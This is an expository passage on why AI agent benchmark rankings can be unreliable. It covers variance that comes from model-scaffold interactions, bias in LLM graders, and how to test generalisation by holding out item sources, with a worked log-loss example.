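Some errors stay the same size however many items the evaluator runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in evaluations of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. The paper's main data were almost 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, using 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

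They measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. Let σ²_M be the variance of the lasting differences between models, σ²_IM the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, σ²_MA the variance from models working better with some scaffolds than others, and σ²_e the remaining variance. With n tasks and h scaffolds, the reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{IM}^2/n+\sigma_{MA}^2/h+\sigma_e^2/(nh)}$$

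As n grows, two terms in the denominator approach zero, but σ²_MA/h does not. Unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks and results from two scaffolds, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 there would require more than 30 scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks.

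The limit depends on whether the claim is about complete systems or their underlying models. For ranking complete systems, each with its own scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. A buyer who will use a particular system can rely on such a ranking for similar tasks, but someone who wants to know which underlying model is better needs results from several scaffolds.

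For claims about agents in general, adding different benchmarks helps more than adding tasks from the same one. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also compared their model rankings with the rankings on four benchmarks they had not used. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by average score. Only 6 to 20 models were available for each comparison, so the difference is quite uncertain.

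A biased grader causes a similar problem. If a language model marks the answers and is too generous to one style of writing, adding items only narrows the error bar around the wrong score. This can happen even when the model agrees closely with human graders. For most measures of agreement on ratings from 1 to 5, Arawjo found that false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. Researchers can correct the score by having people grade a random subset of the answers, estimating the model's average marking error from it, and subtracting that error from the full result.

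### Holding out items by source

Before relying on the infinite-population claim, an evaluator can test it by predicting the results for sources left out of the analysis. A source might be an author, a code repository, a template or a month of publication. Holding out random items is much less informative, because items from every source then appear on both sides of the split.

According to Thomas and colleagues, an early handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST took its training data from Census workers and its official test data from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from the Census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing.

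Suppose a benchmark has ten sources with 20 items each. The evaluator sets one source aside, and the model passes 126 of the other 180 items, or 70%. Before looking at the remaining source, the evaluator records a probability for each possible score on it under two statistical models. The first assumes all items share one success rate θ, with a uniform prior. The second lets the success rate vary between sources, with a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same source, estimated from the other nine sources. Both predict about 14 passes, but the standard deviation is 2.2 under the first and 3.5 under the second.

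The evaluator then scores each model by its log loss, where lower is better.

| Result on the held-out source | Probability, single rate | Log loss | Probability, varying rates | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 18% | 1.70 | 10% | 2.26 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.6% | 5.16 | 2.9% | 3.56 |

The single-rate model predicts better than the other model when the new source is ordinary, but worse, and by a larger margin, when the source is unusual. One source therefore can't show which model predicts better overall. The evaluator should hold out each source in turn, refit both models each time, and add up each model's losses.

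Another check is to count the results that fall outside their 95% prediction intervals. If the predictions are correct and roughly independent, three or more misses among ten sources would occur only about 1% of the time. Many misses in both directions suggest that sources differ more than the model allows, while misses that all fall below the interval and come from recent sources suggest drift or leakage. A claim about future items should be tested by predicting results on the newest sources only from older ones.

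If a model with varying rates predicts better, the evaluator should use it to calculate the error bar for new sources. In this example, with ten sources, the 95% margin for the average over an unlimited supply of new sources is about 11 points. It would be about 6 points if all 200 items shared one rate.
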